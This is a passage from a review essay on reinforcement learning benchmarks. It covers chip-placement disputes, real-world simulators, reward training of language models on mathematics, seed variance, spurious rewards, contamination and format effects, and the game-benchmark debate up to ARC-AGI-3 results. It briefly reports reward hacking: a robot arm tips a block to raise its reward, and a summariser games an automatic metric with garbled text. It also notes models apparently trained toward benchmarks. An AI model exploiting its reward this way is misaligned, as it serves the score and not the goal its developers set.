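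Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in 2024 that the San Diego group had not run their method as published. They said the group had skipped pre-training, in which the agent practises on other circuits before it sees the new one. The group had also, they said, used a twentieth as many processes to collect experience and half as many graphics processors, stopped training too early, and tested on chips that were not representative of modern ones. *Nature* did not retract the paper, but published an addendum by its authors that year.

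Each side's evidence supports a narrower claim than the one it makes. The San Diego results suggest that someone who downloads the code and trains it on a modest budget won't beat existing tools, but they don't measure how well the fully pre-trained agent performs. Google's use of the method shows that its engineers found the layouts worth using, but not that the method is better than the alternatives. Settling the question would require testing all the methods on the same modern chips with comparable computing budgets, and checking the finished designs with industrial tools. This is hard for outsiders to do because commercial chip designs are secret.

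*A2Perf* also leaves open whether reinforcement learning lays out chips better than simulated annealing or commercial software, because it tested neither. Uchendu and colleagues, several of whom work at Google DeepMind, compared three learning methods on a public processor design called Ariane. With ten seeds each, PPO had the best average score (−0.99, where higher is better), ahead of imitation learning (−1.10) and double DQN (−1.13). When one trained agent laid out the chip repeatedly, PPO's results varied a fifth as much as double DQN's. Designers refine these layouts by hand, so a consistent starting point is useful.

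Uchendu and colleagues also compared the energy used in training. PPO took 121 kilowatt-hours, double DQN 108, and imitation learning 0.11. But imitation learning needs examples, and they estimate that producing them took another 48 kilowatt-hours. This may be too low, because they count the average energy used to train the agents that generated the examples, not the total. A dataset made by ten agents would therefore count as taking no more energy than a dataset made by one.

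### Benchmarks modelled on real uses

Few researchers have a chip factory or a fleet of balloons, so some have built simulators of practical problems instead. Salaorni, De Paola and colleagues (2025), in *Gym4ReaL*, offer six, several of which use historical data. They ran standard algorithms on each and compared them with simple rules:

| Task | Algorithm | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
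| Releasing water from a dam | PPO | Random, average or maximum release, and a rule that follows recent demand | PPO better, with fewer overflows |
| Running a lift at the end of the working day | Q-learning and SARSA, without neural networks | Random moves, or serving the longest or shortest queue first | Both better, Q-learning best |
| Managing a battery on a small power grid | PPO | Four fixed rules | PPO earned more, but its results varied widely |
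| Picking up small objects with a robot arm | PPO | One fixed action for grasping, random choice for the order | PPO better |
| Trading euros against dollars | PPO and DQN | Always holding one position | Neither consistently better |
| Running the pumps of a town's water network | DQN | Random choice, either of two pumps alone, and the network's default rules | DQN better and steadier |

The algorithms beat their baselines on five of the six tasks, whereas hand-written programs usually won in Mahmood and colleagues' robot tests. Weak baselines probably explain much of the difference. The dam baseline released water at random, which no operator would do, and the robot baseline picked objects in random order, which is easy to beat. The water network is a better test because its default rules respond to the level in the tanks. On the trading task, both algorithms at least reduced the daily swings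 in profit and loss.

Salaorni and colleagues state that a strong score on their tasks doesn't guarantee the same performance in real use. Their simulators include some real-world difficulties, such as changing markets and equipment the agent only partly controls. But an agent can practise on them any number of times, and a simulated flood in a town lowers its score by only a few points.

*A2Perf* covers three practical tasks: chip placement, filling in web forms, and making a simulated four-legged robot walk like a dog. Besides scores, Uchendu and colleagues measured reliability and computing needs, which sometimes matter more to a user. Training the web agent with PPO took up to 2.3 terabytes of memory because hundreds of browsers had to run at once. The trained agent needed only about 2 gigabytes and chose each action in 120 milliseconds, so a laboratory without enough memory to train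 it could still use it.

On the walking task, the average scores of PPO and SAC were too close to separate. During training, PPO had about half SAC's risk of sudden or lasting drops in performance. After training, SAC was steadier from one attempt to the next, and its worst attempts scored 3.7 times better than PPO's. An engineer who trains on the physical robot might therefore prefer PPO, because a sudden drop in performance can make the robot fall. An engineer who trains in simulation before running the robot would have more reason to choose SAC.

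## Reinforcement learning on language models

The releases of OpenAI's o1 in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 set off a surge of research on training language models by reinforcement learning, mostly to solve mathematics problems. The benchmarks are now exam questions instead of Atari games, but researchers still infer from a higher score that a method is better. Luck, tuning, weak baselines and the choice of benchmark can make these comparisons misleading too.

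### How the training works

A language model writes its answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model is the policy, each token is an action, and a complete answer is an episode. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a program finds the final answer in the text, compares it with the known solution and gives a reward of 1 or 0. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls this check simple but brittle, because a correct answer written in an unexpected form can get no reward. Many prompts therefore ask the model to put its final answer in a box, using a typesetting command that the program can look for.

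The usual algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes as a variant of PPO that needs less memory. In place of PPO's value network, GRPO has the model write several answers to the same problem and compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely, within PPO's clipping limits. If all eight answers are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to training.

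### Twenty tests of the same model

A language model normally picks each token at random according to its predicted probabilities, so its score on a benchmark changes from one run to the next. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured this variation in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. They tested nine open models, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, using 20 random seeds each. The benchmarks were AIME'24, with 30 competition problems, AMC'23, with 40, and the larger MATH-500.

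Scores varied by 5 to 15 percentage points across seeds, and varied most on the two small tests, where a single question is worth 3.3 or 2.5 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues call the 5 to 15 points a standard deviation, but the upper end looks more like a range. With independent answers to 30 questions, the standard deviation of the score can't be much above 9 points, and elsewhere they report standard deviations of around 4 or 5 points for AIME'24.

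Other details of the test also affected scores. Changing the *temperature*, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, moved scores by up to 15 points. Running the same model on different computing clusters moved AIME'24 scores by up to 8 points.

The researchers then retested published models under one protocol, with the same hardware and software, sampling settings tuned for each model, and ten seeds on the small tests. Four of the models came from the same starting point, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, with further reinforcement learning. Their AIME'24 scores all fell:

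| Model | Reported score | Score under the common protocol |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRS3 | 46.7% | 29.7% |
| FastCuRL | 43.1% | 36.3% |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1% | 37.0% |
| II-Thought | 34.2% | 32.0% |

The OpenRS models no longer had a statistically significant lead over their starting model. DeepScaleR and FastCuRL had one on many of the tests, even though their scores had dropped by six or seven points. A chart caption in the same paper goes too far in suggesting that none of these methods significantly beats the starting model. It compares the gains with the spread of the starting model's scores under different seeds and settings, but an average of ten tests is much more precise than any one of them.

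Reinforcement learning did better when it started from Qwen2.5 base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. The gains were consistently significant, though often no larger than those from ordinary instruction tuning. They were smaller on AIME'25, a newer set of questions, and Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the older test. Overfitting may be the cause, but AIME'25 is also harder and has only 30 questions, so a real gain could fall short of their strict significance threshold.

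Supervised training on worked solutions from larger models gave steadier improvements than reinforcement learning, including on AIME'25. The two methods use different information, because a supervised model trains on a stronger model's step-by-step reasoning, while reinforcement learning provides only a signal for whether the model's own answer was right.

### Evaluation seeds and training seeds

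All 20 seeds in that experiment were *evaluation seeds*, which change the answers that one finished model gives. A *training seed* changes the training run, which produces a different model. Testing DeepScaleR a thousand times would measure that model very precisely but wouldn't show whether the same training recipe would work again.

If researchers train $n$ models with different seeds and test each one $K$ times, the variance of the average score is

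$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{train}}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{test}}^2}{nK}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{train}}$ is the spread between training runs and $\sigma_{\text{test}}$ the spread between tests of one model. Suppose both are 5 points. One model tested once has a standard error of 7.1 points, and testing it 30 times only reduces this to 5.1. Training ten models and testing each once reduces it to 2.2.

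In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) found that the number of training runs needed, such as the 99 per method for a 2-point gain, depends heavily on the set-up. When Verma stored a model's weights in a compact 4-bit format, the spread between runs fell to about a third of its previous size, and the number of runs needed to support one claim fell from 56 to about 7.

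Small tests can also lead researchers to keep the wrong snapshot of a model. One of Verma's snapshots scored 66.7% on about 36 trivia questions but 55.6% on 500. With 36 questions, the 95% margin of error is about 16 points either way, which is larger than most differences between neighbouring snapshots.

### Random rewards and wrong answers

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had little or nothing to do with being right. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training, and its scores then rose by these amounts, in percentage points:

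| What earned a reward | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 | +15.3 |
| The model's own most common answer before training | +27.1 | – |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 | +10.2 |
| Nothing: a coin toss decided | +21.4 | +10.2 |
| Any answer in a box | +13.8 | +10.3 |

A researcher who tested a new reward only on Qwen could easily have mistaken a useless reward for a good one. Rewards given at random or for wrong answers usually did little for Llama and OLMo2 models, or made them worse, although rewards for correct answers still helped. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than any of the models, rewards for correct answers had a clear advantage even on Qwen, and the other rewards changed its score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

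The Qwen model's existing tendency to write Python code partly explains this. Before reinforcement learning, 65% of its MATH-500 answers contained code, though it could not run the code and only predicted the output. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training raised the share with code to more than 90%, even with random rewards.

To check whether the code itself helped, Shao and colleagues made models begin every answer with a statement that it would use Python, without further training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose by 15.0 points, while Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's fell by 21.6. But code can't be the whole explanation, because the Qwen model improved just as much on MATH-500, though less on harder tests, when the researchers rewarded wrong answers only if they contained no Python.

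Rewards assigned by coin toss can strengthen a useful habit, even though on average they reward and penalise every answer equally. Shao and colleagues attribute this to PPO's clipping, which GRPO inherits. Clipping stops updates from encouraging a rare token after a small rise in its probability. But with the usual 20% limit, a token that the model picks 90% of the time would have to reach 108% to be clipped, so the upper limit never applies to it. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model already does most.

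Their runs without clipping did not show the same rise, but when these were repeated with other training seeds, performance rose or fell by chance. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found similar instability with standard GRPO, which uses clipping: random rewards improved the model under one seed and made it worse under another. Two other algorithms, RLOO and REBEL, left performance about the same under random rewards. The 21.4-point gain is therefore good evidence that random rewards can produce a large rise, but not that they usually do.

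*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the difference between Qwen and Llama but attributed it to contamination, meaning that Qwen had probably seen the test questions before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Before training, Qwen also scored higher on MATH-500 when the researchers left out the chat template, the standard text placed around each question. Much of its apparent improvement from training only brought it up to that score.

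Later work disagrees about the explanation. The first version of *Spurious Rewards* left the exact mechanism to future work, but its February 2026 revision presents clipping as the explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that the clipping bias is too small to provide a learning signal and that some models outside the Qwen family also improve. It also reports that its training problems are not among Qwen2.5-Math's listed training data. This addresses contamination of the training problems, but not whether Qwen had already seen the test questions.

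*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained models with random rewards on strings of random tokens. For OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama models, the results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a maths problem came before the string. The paper's explanation is that the instruction brings out useful behaviour, which random updates can then reinforce.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. Some of the explanations are compatible, however. A model may already have memorised solutions or a habit of writing code before reinforcement learning, and clipping or lucky seeds might then cause training without useful feedback to amplify them.

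If training mostly brings out existing abilities, the starting model should be able to solve the same problems given enough attempts. In *MATH-Beyond*, Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report that existing base models solve nearly all of MATH-500 and AIME 2024 with 1,024 attempts per question. The AIME result is weaker evidence because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 tries about 64% of the time. Verma's results, with fewer attempts, also suggest that training mostly brings out existing abilities. In one experiment, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the first attempt by about two points but lowered the share of questions solved at least once in 64 attempts by about three.

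### Baselines that scored too low

A model can also seem to improve because researchers underestimated its score before training. In a 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores reported in seven popular papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official figures and standardised tests. Most of the papers reported starting scores that were much too low. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model does when tested properly.

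Chandak and colleagues suspect that the papers' baseline scores were too low because of unsuitable prompts, sampling settings and length limits, and because grading programs failed to recognise correct answers. Some of the official scores came from prompts with worked examples, which the papers' own tests lacked, so the two sets of scores are not always directly comparable. Chandak and colleagues reply that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat a few examples in the prompt, which require no training.

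The Qwen results make this criticism plausible. Shao and colleagues found that even irrelevant placeholder text in the prompt could raise the untrained model's score considerably. But a starting score that is too low inflates every gain measured from it by the same amount, so it would overstate the 21.4-point gain from random rewards and leave the 7.7-point lead of correct rewards over random ones unchanged.

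Test settings can reverse a result. Verma compared a trained 14-billion-parameter model with its starting model and found that the trained model scored 16.7 points higher when both always chose the most likely token. With "thinking mode" on, which lets the models reason at length before answering, the trained model scored 23.6 points lower.

### Training on the test questions

Even a carefully measured gain may apply only to questions like those in training. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, asked whether standard tests would reveal this. They trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training questions and another, the "oracle", directly on its test questions, then tested both on the test questions. The *Oracle Performance Gap* (OPG) is

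$$\text{OPG} = \frac{P_{\text{oracle}} - P_{\text{train}}}{P_{\text{oracle}}}$$

where $P$ is the share of test questions each copy answers correctly on its first attempt. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the results were:

| Benchmark | Before training | RL on training questions | RL on test questions | OPG, RL | OPG, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8% | 74.0% | 74.0% | −0.05% | 34.6% |
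| GSM8K | 88.4% | 91.7% | 91.9% | 0.2% | 4.7% |
| DeepScaleR | 35.7% | 42.4% | 42.6% | 0.7% | 36.0% |

Training on the test questions with reinforcement learning gave almost no advantage. Chen and colleagues conclude that a high score on unseen questions is no longer strong evidence that a model generalises.

Another explanation is that reinforcement learning is a poor way to memorise answers. The reward indicates only whether an answer was right, while supervised training shows the model the solution. The supervised comparison is also odd, because supervised training lowered the model's score from 68.8% to 64.2%, even when it used the MATH test questions. Reinforcement learning on a tenth of the MATH training questions was enough to reach 73.6%, which fits the idea that it mostly brings out existing abilities. A gap near zero is therefore not enough to show that the benchmark is at fault.

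Chen and colleagues' other tests are more direct evidence of narrow learning:

- **Difficulty.** They trained five models, each on one difficulty level of MATH. Those trained on hard problems did well on easy ones, but those trained on easy problems struggled with hard ones. The five models' average scores over all levels were nearly identical, so the average hid the difference.
- **Distribution.** They grouped 44,785 problems by similarity of meaning and trained on 2,000 from the centre of one group. On the problems least like those, the trained models did worse than the model they had started from.
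- **Premise.** They changed the premises of questions so that a remembered solution would no longer work. Accuracy for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 74.8% to 41.2%.

The distribution test is the most informative about training because it includes the untrained model's score. The drop after a change of premise shows that the model's reasoning is fragile, but it might have been just as fragile before reinforcement learning.

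### Gains outside mathematics

Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, found that when a model trained on mathematics also improves on general knowledge or science questions, much of the gain can come from where the model writes its answer. Developers often report such gains and take them as a sign of better reasoning.

In one example, Qwen2.5-7B answers a question about running speed by writing that the correct answer is B. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, it gives the same answer but puts the B in a box. A scoring program that reads only boxed answers marks the first answer wrong and the second right. On 500 science questions from the ARC-Challenge test, the gain after training was 30.6 points with this program. It was 9.8 points when the same outputs were scored with a program that could also read answers stated in the text.

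Lyu repeated the comparison on three multiple-choice tests with four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, each pair a base model and its trained version. The average gain was 22.5 points with scoring programs copied from public code but only 4.0 with the more flexible program, so about 82% of the reported gain came from a change in format. When independent language models read the answers instead, the figure was 77%, so the result doesn't depend much on Lyu's own program. Prompting the models to box their answers didn't solve the problem, because the trained models followed that instruction more often than the base models did.

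The developers of these models may not have used the same prompts or scoring programs, so the 82% can't be subtracted from their published gains. That figure also doesn't apply to every model. For a 32-billion-parameter pair of models trained with a different recipe, almost none of the gain came from format, because the base model already put its answers in boxes when asked. Researchers can check their own results the same way, without retraining, by scoring saved answers with a second program.

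## The debate over what game benchmarks say about the real world

Researchers disagree about whether results on games carry over to other problems. Critics usually cite agents that fail when their game is changed, while defenders cite methods that were developed on games and later used in products. Both can be right, because a policy can be useless outside its game even if the method that trained it works elsewhere. It therefore helps to check whether each argument is about policies, methods or rankings of methods.

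### Cheap data, fixed rules and a clear score

Developers can give an agent as much practice in a game as they can pay for. Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, calculated that Rainbow needs about 18 million frames, or 83 hours of play, to reach a human-level median score on Atari. Most people pick up an Atari game in minutes. Richard Socher, formerly chief AI scientist at Salesforce, made a similar complaint to VentureBeat in 2022, in an article that cites OpenAI Five, which played the equivalent of 180 years of Dota 2 every day for weeks.

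Games supply almost unlimited data, which is mainly a problem for transferring algorithm rankings to the real world. Rankings can reverse between short and long Atari runs, so an algorithm that wins with unlimited training may lose when data is scarce. Atari 100k partly addresses this by limiting agents to two hours of play. Abundant data can help policies transfer, since agents need to train on many varied levels to cope with new ones. Whether it is a problem for transferring methods depends on the application. Loon could simulate tens of millions of hours of balloon flight, but a company that can train agents only on its real customers cannot generate data this way.

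The second complaint is that the games' rules and pictures never change. An essay in MIT Technology Review calls the result the "big baby problem": algorithms have grown more sophisticated without facing real-world difficulties. In it, Amy Zhang, then a PhD student at McGill University, compares using Atari to training and testing a water-pouring robot at a single sink. When Zhang and two collaborators replaced the black background of Atari games with randomly chosen video clips, so that an agent could no longer memorise every screen, existing algorithms did much worse.

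This is a strong argument about policies, and the later HackAtari results support it. It is a weaker argument about rankings, because the best algorithm may still be the best even if every algorithm's score falls. The video clips also make only the picture more realistic and leave the game's rules as fixed as before.

Luca Weihs of the Allen Institute for AI told VentureBeat that even the best game-playing systems adapt poorly to new situations. VentureBeat also reported that ordinary players found reliable ways to beat OpenAI Five within days. OpenAI's paper *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that 29 teams won a total of 42 games during the four days of public play. If one team won ten in a row, as Canaan and colleagues report, the other 28 had at most 32 wins between them, so most of them won only once. These results are good evidence that one team had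 a reliable method, but they are not good evidence that many teams did.

The third complaint is that games come with a score. Outside games, somebody has to write the reward, and agents exploit mistakes in it. Irpan describes a robot arm that was supposed to lift a red block and stack it on a blue one. For the lifting stage, the reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the policy learned to tip the block over. In another case, Salesforce trained a model to write summaries that scored well on an automatic measure of quality. It scored highest of the models tested, but its summaries were so garbled that the company used a different model.

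On Atari, the score is the goal, so the benchmark can't show how well an algorithm works when the reward is badly chosen. A method developed on Atari can still be useful in the real world, but whoever applies it there has to choose a reward that matches the goal.

Irpan also listed the conditions under which deep reinforcement learning tended to work: nearly unlimited experience, a simplified problem, a way for the agent to play against itself, and a reward that is hard to cheat and arrives often. Critics dislike most of these features in games, but some practical problems have them too. In one Google project, an agent designed neural networks and received each network's accuracy as its reward. It needed about 12,800 attempts to produce a leading design, very few by Atari standards. So games may be a fair guide only to the minority of real problems that resemble them.

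### Skill and practice

François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, makes the most general objection. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge and experience. Unlimited experience or built-in knowledge can produce a system that is very good at a task but can't generalise at all. In remarks quoted by VentureBeat, Chollet said that a large enough model will play any game at a superhuman level if it trains on a dense enough sample of the situations that come up, so another win teaches researchers nothing new.

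This is hard to dispute as an argument about what a trained agent can do, and Canaan and colleagues made much the same point about AlphaStar. But Chollet's definition doesn't rule out using games to compare learning algorithms. If two algorithms start with the same knowledge and get the same two hours of play, the one that scores higher has acquired that skill more efficiently.

The difficulty is making the starting points equal. Atari 100k counts the steps an agent takes in one run, but not the thousands of earlier runs that researchers used to choose the network, the discount factor and the learning rate. Some of what looks like fast learning may be knowledge of Atari that people have built into the algorithm.

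### Jordan's alternative to ranking algorithms

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, object to ranking algorithms by score on any benchmark, game or not. They surveyed 144 empirical reinforcement learning papers from the NeurIPS 2022 conference. Of these, 131 compared scores, and only 51 included an experiment on how an algorithm works.

Their first reason is the number of runs a reliable comparison needs. They ran each of eight standard algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 small, classic tasks, some 37 million runs in all, so they knew the true averages almost exactly. They then drew small samples from these runs, as if each were an ordinary study, and checked whether the 95% confidence intervals contained the true values. With all tasks weighted equally, the intervals were reliable only from 50 or 100 runs per task (the paper gives both figures). At 100 runs, they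 were still about 0.15 wide on a scale of roughly 0 to 1. When the leading algorithms were close, finding the best one could take hundreds or thousands of runs.

Agarwal and colleagues found that about ten runs per game were enough for accurate intervals on Atari 100k. Jordan and colleagues set a stricter standard by requiring the intervals for all eight algorithms to be correct at the same time. They also compare each algorithm with the others, whose averages are uncertain too, rather than with a fixed human score.

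Their second reason would hold even if compute were unlimited. A ranking shows which algorithm scored higher but not why, and someone with a new problem needs to know why. They therefore want researchers to do more *scientific testing*, their term for controlled experiments on how an algorithm works.

Their example compares two ways of making an agent explore. One pays a bonus for trying something unfamiliar:

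$$\tilde{R} = R + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n(s,a)}}$$

Here $R$ is the normal reward, $n(s,a)$ is the number of times the agent has taken action $a$ in state $s$, and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. After 100 tries, the bonus is a tenth of what it was after one. The other method starts each episode in a state the agent has already reached, chosen with probability inversely proportional to the number of visits. If the agent had visited three states 1, 4 and 20 times, it would start in the first 77% of the time, in the second 19% and in the third 4%.

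Jordan and colleagues asked whether each method improves the agent's behaviour everywhere or only along its usual route, rather than comparing final scores as a benchmark would. They used a small maze of four rooms with two goals, one worth 5 points 10 steps from the start and the other worth 10 points 17 steps from the start. Because the maze is small, they could calculate the best possible value of every position and compare it with the value under the agent's policy. They ran each method 100 times.

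Both methods improved the policy over a larger part of the maze than ordinary learning did. Restarting in rarely visited states helped most, and worked about as well as starting in a random position. To the researchers' surprise, none of the methods came close to the best possible values. They suspect the agent should have made smaller adjustments as training went on, and leave testing this for another experiment.

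This result is more useful to an engineer than a ranking. It suggests using restarts when an agent has to act well from many different positions. The idea's limits are also easy to see, since a factory robot usually can't start from any position the way a simulator can. However, the experiment used one small maze and no neural network, so researchers would have to check that the effect also occurs in deep reinforcement learning. Scientific testing doesn't remove the problem of transfer, but it gives researchers a specific claim to test on the new task.

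Jordan and colleagues suggest asking different questions when an experiment is so large that a team can run it only once. They propose freezing a copy of the agent partway through, switching the exploration method, training briefly and measuring the effect, then returning to the frozen copy to try another method. They would keep benchmarks as a final check that an idea still works outside the controlled experiment.

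### Castro's defence of Atari

Castro shares Jordan and colleagues' dislike of contests but, unlike them, concludes that Atari still has several advantages as a tool for studying how algorithms behave. Castro writes that the benchmark might have outlived its usefulness if the only aim were to play Atari well.

People understand Atari games, so reviewers can judge a claim about Breakout more easily than one about stratospheric balloons. The benchmark's roughly 60 games differ in difficulty and in how often they give rewards. Newer benchmarks, unlike Atari, often come from reinforcement learning researchers, who may build in their own assumptions without noticing. Atari is also easy to extend, and researchers have added versions that hide part of the screen, give the agent a list of objects, or let several agents play together.

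Castro makes six recommendations:

1. State exactly how the software, with all its settings, corresponds to the mathematical problem that the algorithm is supposed to solve.
2. Report the discount factors used in training and in scoring, and score all the algorithms with the same one.
3. Explain why the length of training suits the question.
4. Tune on some games and compare algorithms only on others.
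5. Look at results game by game instead of relying on averages.
6. Prefer benchmarks that are well understood, varied, free of the experimenter's bias and easy to extend.

These would make Atari results more informative, and most require few resources. The fourth and fifth are directly relevant to ranking transfer because they would show whether a gain holds on games not used for tuning and which kinds of game it depends on.

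The argument from independent design rules out only tasks that researchers designed to suit an algorithm, and researchers have had since 2013 to fit their algorithms to the tasks. Castro also has an interest in the benchmark, as a co-developer of Dopamine and of the version of Atari with continuous actions, though so do most people who know the benchmark well.

Castro expects that insights from careful work on Atari will probably apply to language models too, and notes that those models rest on decades of research done without chatbots in mind. This history is a good reason to fund varied research, but it isn't evidence that Atari in particular is a good place to do it. Voelcker and colleagues ended their study of the two Hopper tasks by asking what the field's benchmarks represent, and Castro's recommendations would help answer that question.

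Other defenders stress convenience. Bryan Catanzaro of Nvidia, which sells gaming hardware, told VentureBeat that games are "clearly defined sandboxes" with rules and objectives that the real world lacks. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had told the outlet in 2018 that games are a convenient proving ground for algorithms meant for real problems. Both men defend games as a place to develop methods, so an agent's failure on an altered game doesn't refute their claims.

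Noam Brown, then at Meta, took a middle position, holding that a game is a good benchmark if playing it well requires techniques that are harder for machines than for people. Simple bots have beaten people at Counter-Strike, a team shooting game, since the 1990s because they react quickly and aim accurately, even though the game seems to demand planning and cooperation.

### Methods that left the games

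PPO is the algorithm that has been applied furthest from its original benchmarks. OpenAI developed it in 2017, testing it on simulated robots and Atari games, and in 2022 used it to train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, to follow instructions. People ranked the model's answers, a second network learned to predict their preferences, and PPO trained the model to write answers that this network rated highly.

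The core of the algorithm stayed the same when researchers moved from games to language models, but much around it changed. The policy started as a model that could already write, whereas an Atari agent starts from random weights. The researchers added a penalty for drifting too far from that initial model. They also had to build the reward, which a game would have supplied. Later developers changed the method further with GRPO and with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from people's choices without reinforcement learning.

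PPO's success with language models doesn't show that Atari rankings transfer to other tasks. Rainbow beat PPO on most games in Kaiser and colleagues' longer Atari runs, yet developers used PPO to train language models. On Atari, Rainbow estimates a value for each of at most 18 actions, an approach poorly suited to a model that chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. Atari scores don't measure the features that made PPO useful for language models, such as its ability to adjust an existing policy in small steps.

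AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, uses a neural network to guide a search through possible moves and learns by playing against itself. DeepMind later recast other problems as games for similar programs. AlphaTensor (2022) searched for ways to multiply matrices in fewer steps, and AlphaDev (2023) searched for faster sorting routines, some of which went into a standard C++ library. MuZero, which learns a model of the rules as it plays, helped YouTube compress videos by deciding how much data to use for each frame.

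These are practical uses, and they required substantial adaptation. AlphaTensor, for example, used a new network design for its matrix problem and learned partly from artificial examples with known solutions. All three problems have exact rules, practice that is easy to repeat and results that a computer can check, which critics say the real world lacks. Systems based on AlphaZero are therefore good evidence that methods can move from games to problems with the same structure, but much weaker evidence that they would work for a household robot.

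Castro lists ten deployments of reinforcement learning, including matching drivers with riders at Lyft, managing stock at Amazon and tuning gas turbines at Siemens. Two are in video games, Ubisoft's *Roller Champions* and Sony's *Gran Turismo*. Another is the balloon controller, which is no longer in use, and another is Google's disputed chip design. Castro notes that most, if not all, needed a team of experts. Lyft's engineers mention extensive engineering, realistic simulators and parameter tuning.

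The list is still longer than it was in 2018, when Irpan could find only two practical uses, both at Google. When people asked whether reinforcement learning could solve their problem, Irpan told them it couldn't, and estimated that this answer was right at least 70% of the time.

A list of successes can't show how well games predict usefulness, because it leaves out the failures. Suppose that 1,000 algorithms have beaten their rivals on Atari and that ten of them later proved useful elsewhere. The ten would make an impressive list. Judging whether winning on Atari predicts usefulness would also require knowing how many of the losing algorithms would have proved useful, and hardly anyone tries those. Companies also seldom publish projects that they abandon. The record therefore shows that methods can transfer from games to other uses, often with a great deal of extra work, but not what share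 of them do.

A few cases test transfer more directly. VentureBeat reports that researchers used Go-Explore, a method known for its scores on Montezuma's Revenge, to improve the training of a robot arm. The learning rule that Oh and colleagues discovered on Atari worked on other benchmarks without changes, though these were all games or simulated worlds.

### General models on unfamiliar games

For most of this history, agents trained on the games they played. General models such as GPT-6 or Gemini 4 can play games they have never seen, so researchers can now use games to test policy transfer directly.

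*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, introduces puzzle games made for this purpose. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and gets no instructions, not even the aim of the game. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people who are also new to the game, so blind trial and error lowers the score. People can solve all the games, but in March 2026 the leading models scored below 1%.

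That changed within months. The table gives some of the scores from ARC Prize's *Results*, next to those on ARC-AGI-2, an older set of coloured-grid puzzles in which nothing moves:

| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 | 2 September | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | 83.9% | 72.4% |
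| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 95.8% | 100% |

Rankings transferred poorly between the two tests, although the same organisation made both. Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small are about two points apart on the older puzzles and 70 points apart on the games.

Part of the variation comes from the *harness*, the program that shows the game to the model and passes on its moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness threw away the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves as the record grew. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

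The Decoder reported this as a win over Opus 5's 30.2%, but the two scores come from different games. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the non-public games and 13.3% on the public ones with the same official harness, so the public games seem easier, at least for that model. Chollet accepted general-purpose settings as long as developers report them along with the cost.

The harness still mattered for a much stronger model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning. With the second harness, it needed fewer actions on 96% of the levels than the median person who finished the level. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games, so a score of 100% is well above typical human play.

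Chollet's old objection could apply even here. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how developers can train a model to score well on a benchmark without seeing its hidden tasks. The model invents millions of similar tasks, solves them, checks the answers and trains on the successful reasoning. The foundation believes that something like this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier benchmarks. As evidence, it cites Gemini 3, whose reasoning used the puzzles' numbering of colours although the prompt didn't mention it. This suggests that the model's training data included a lot of material from these puzzles.

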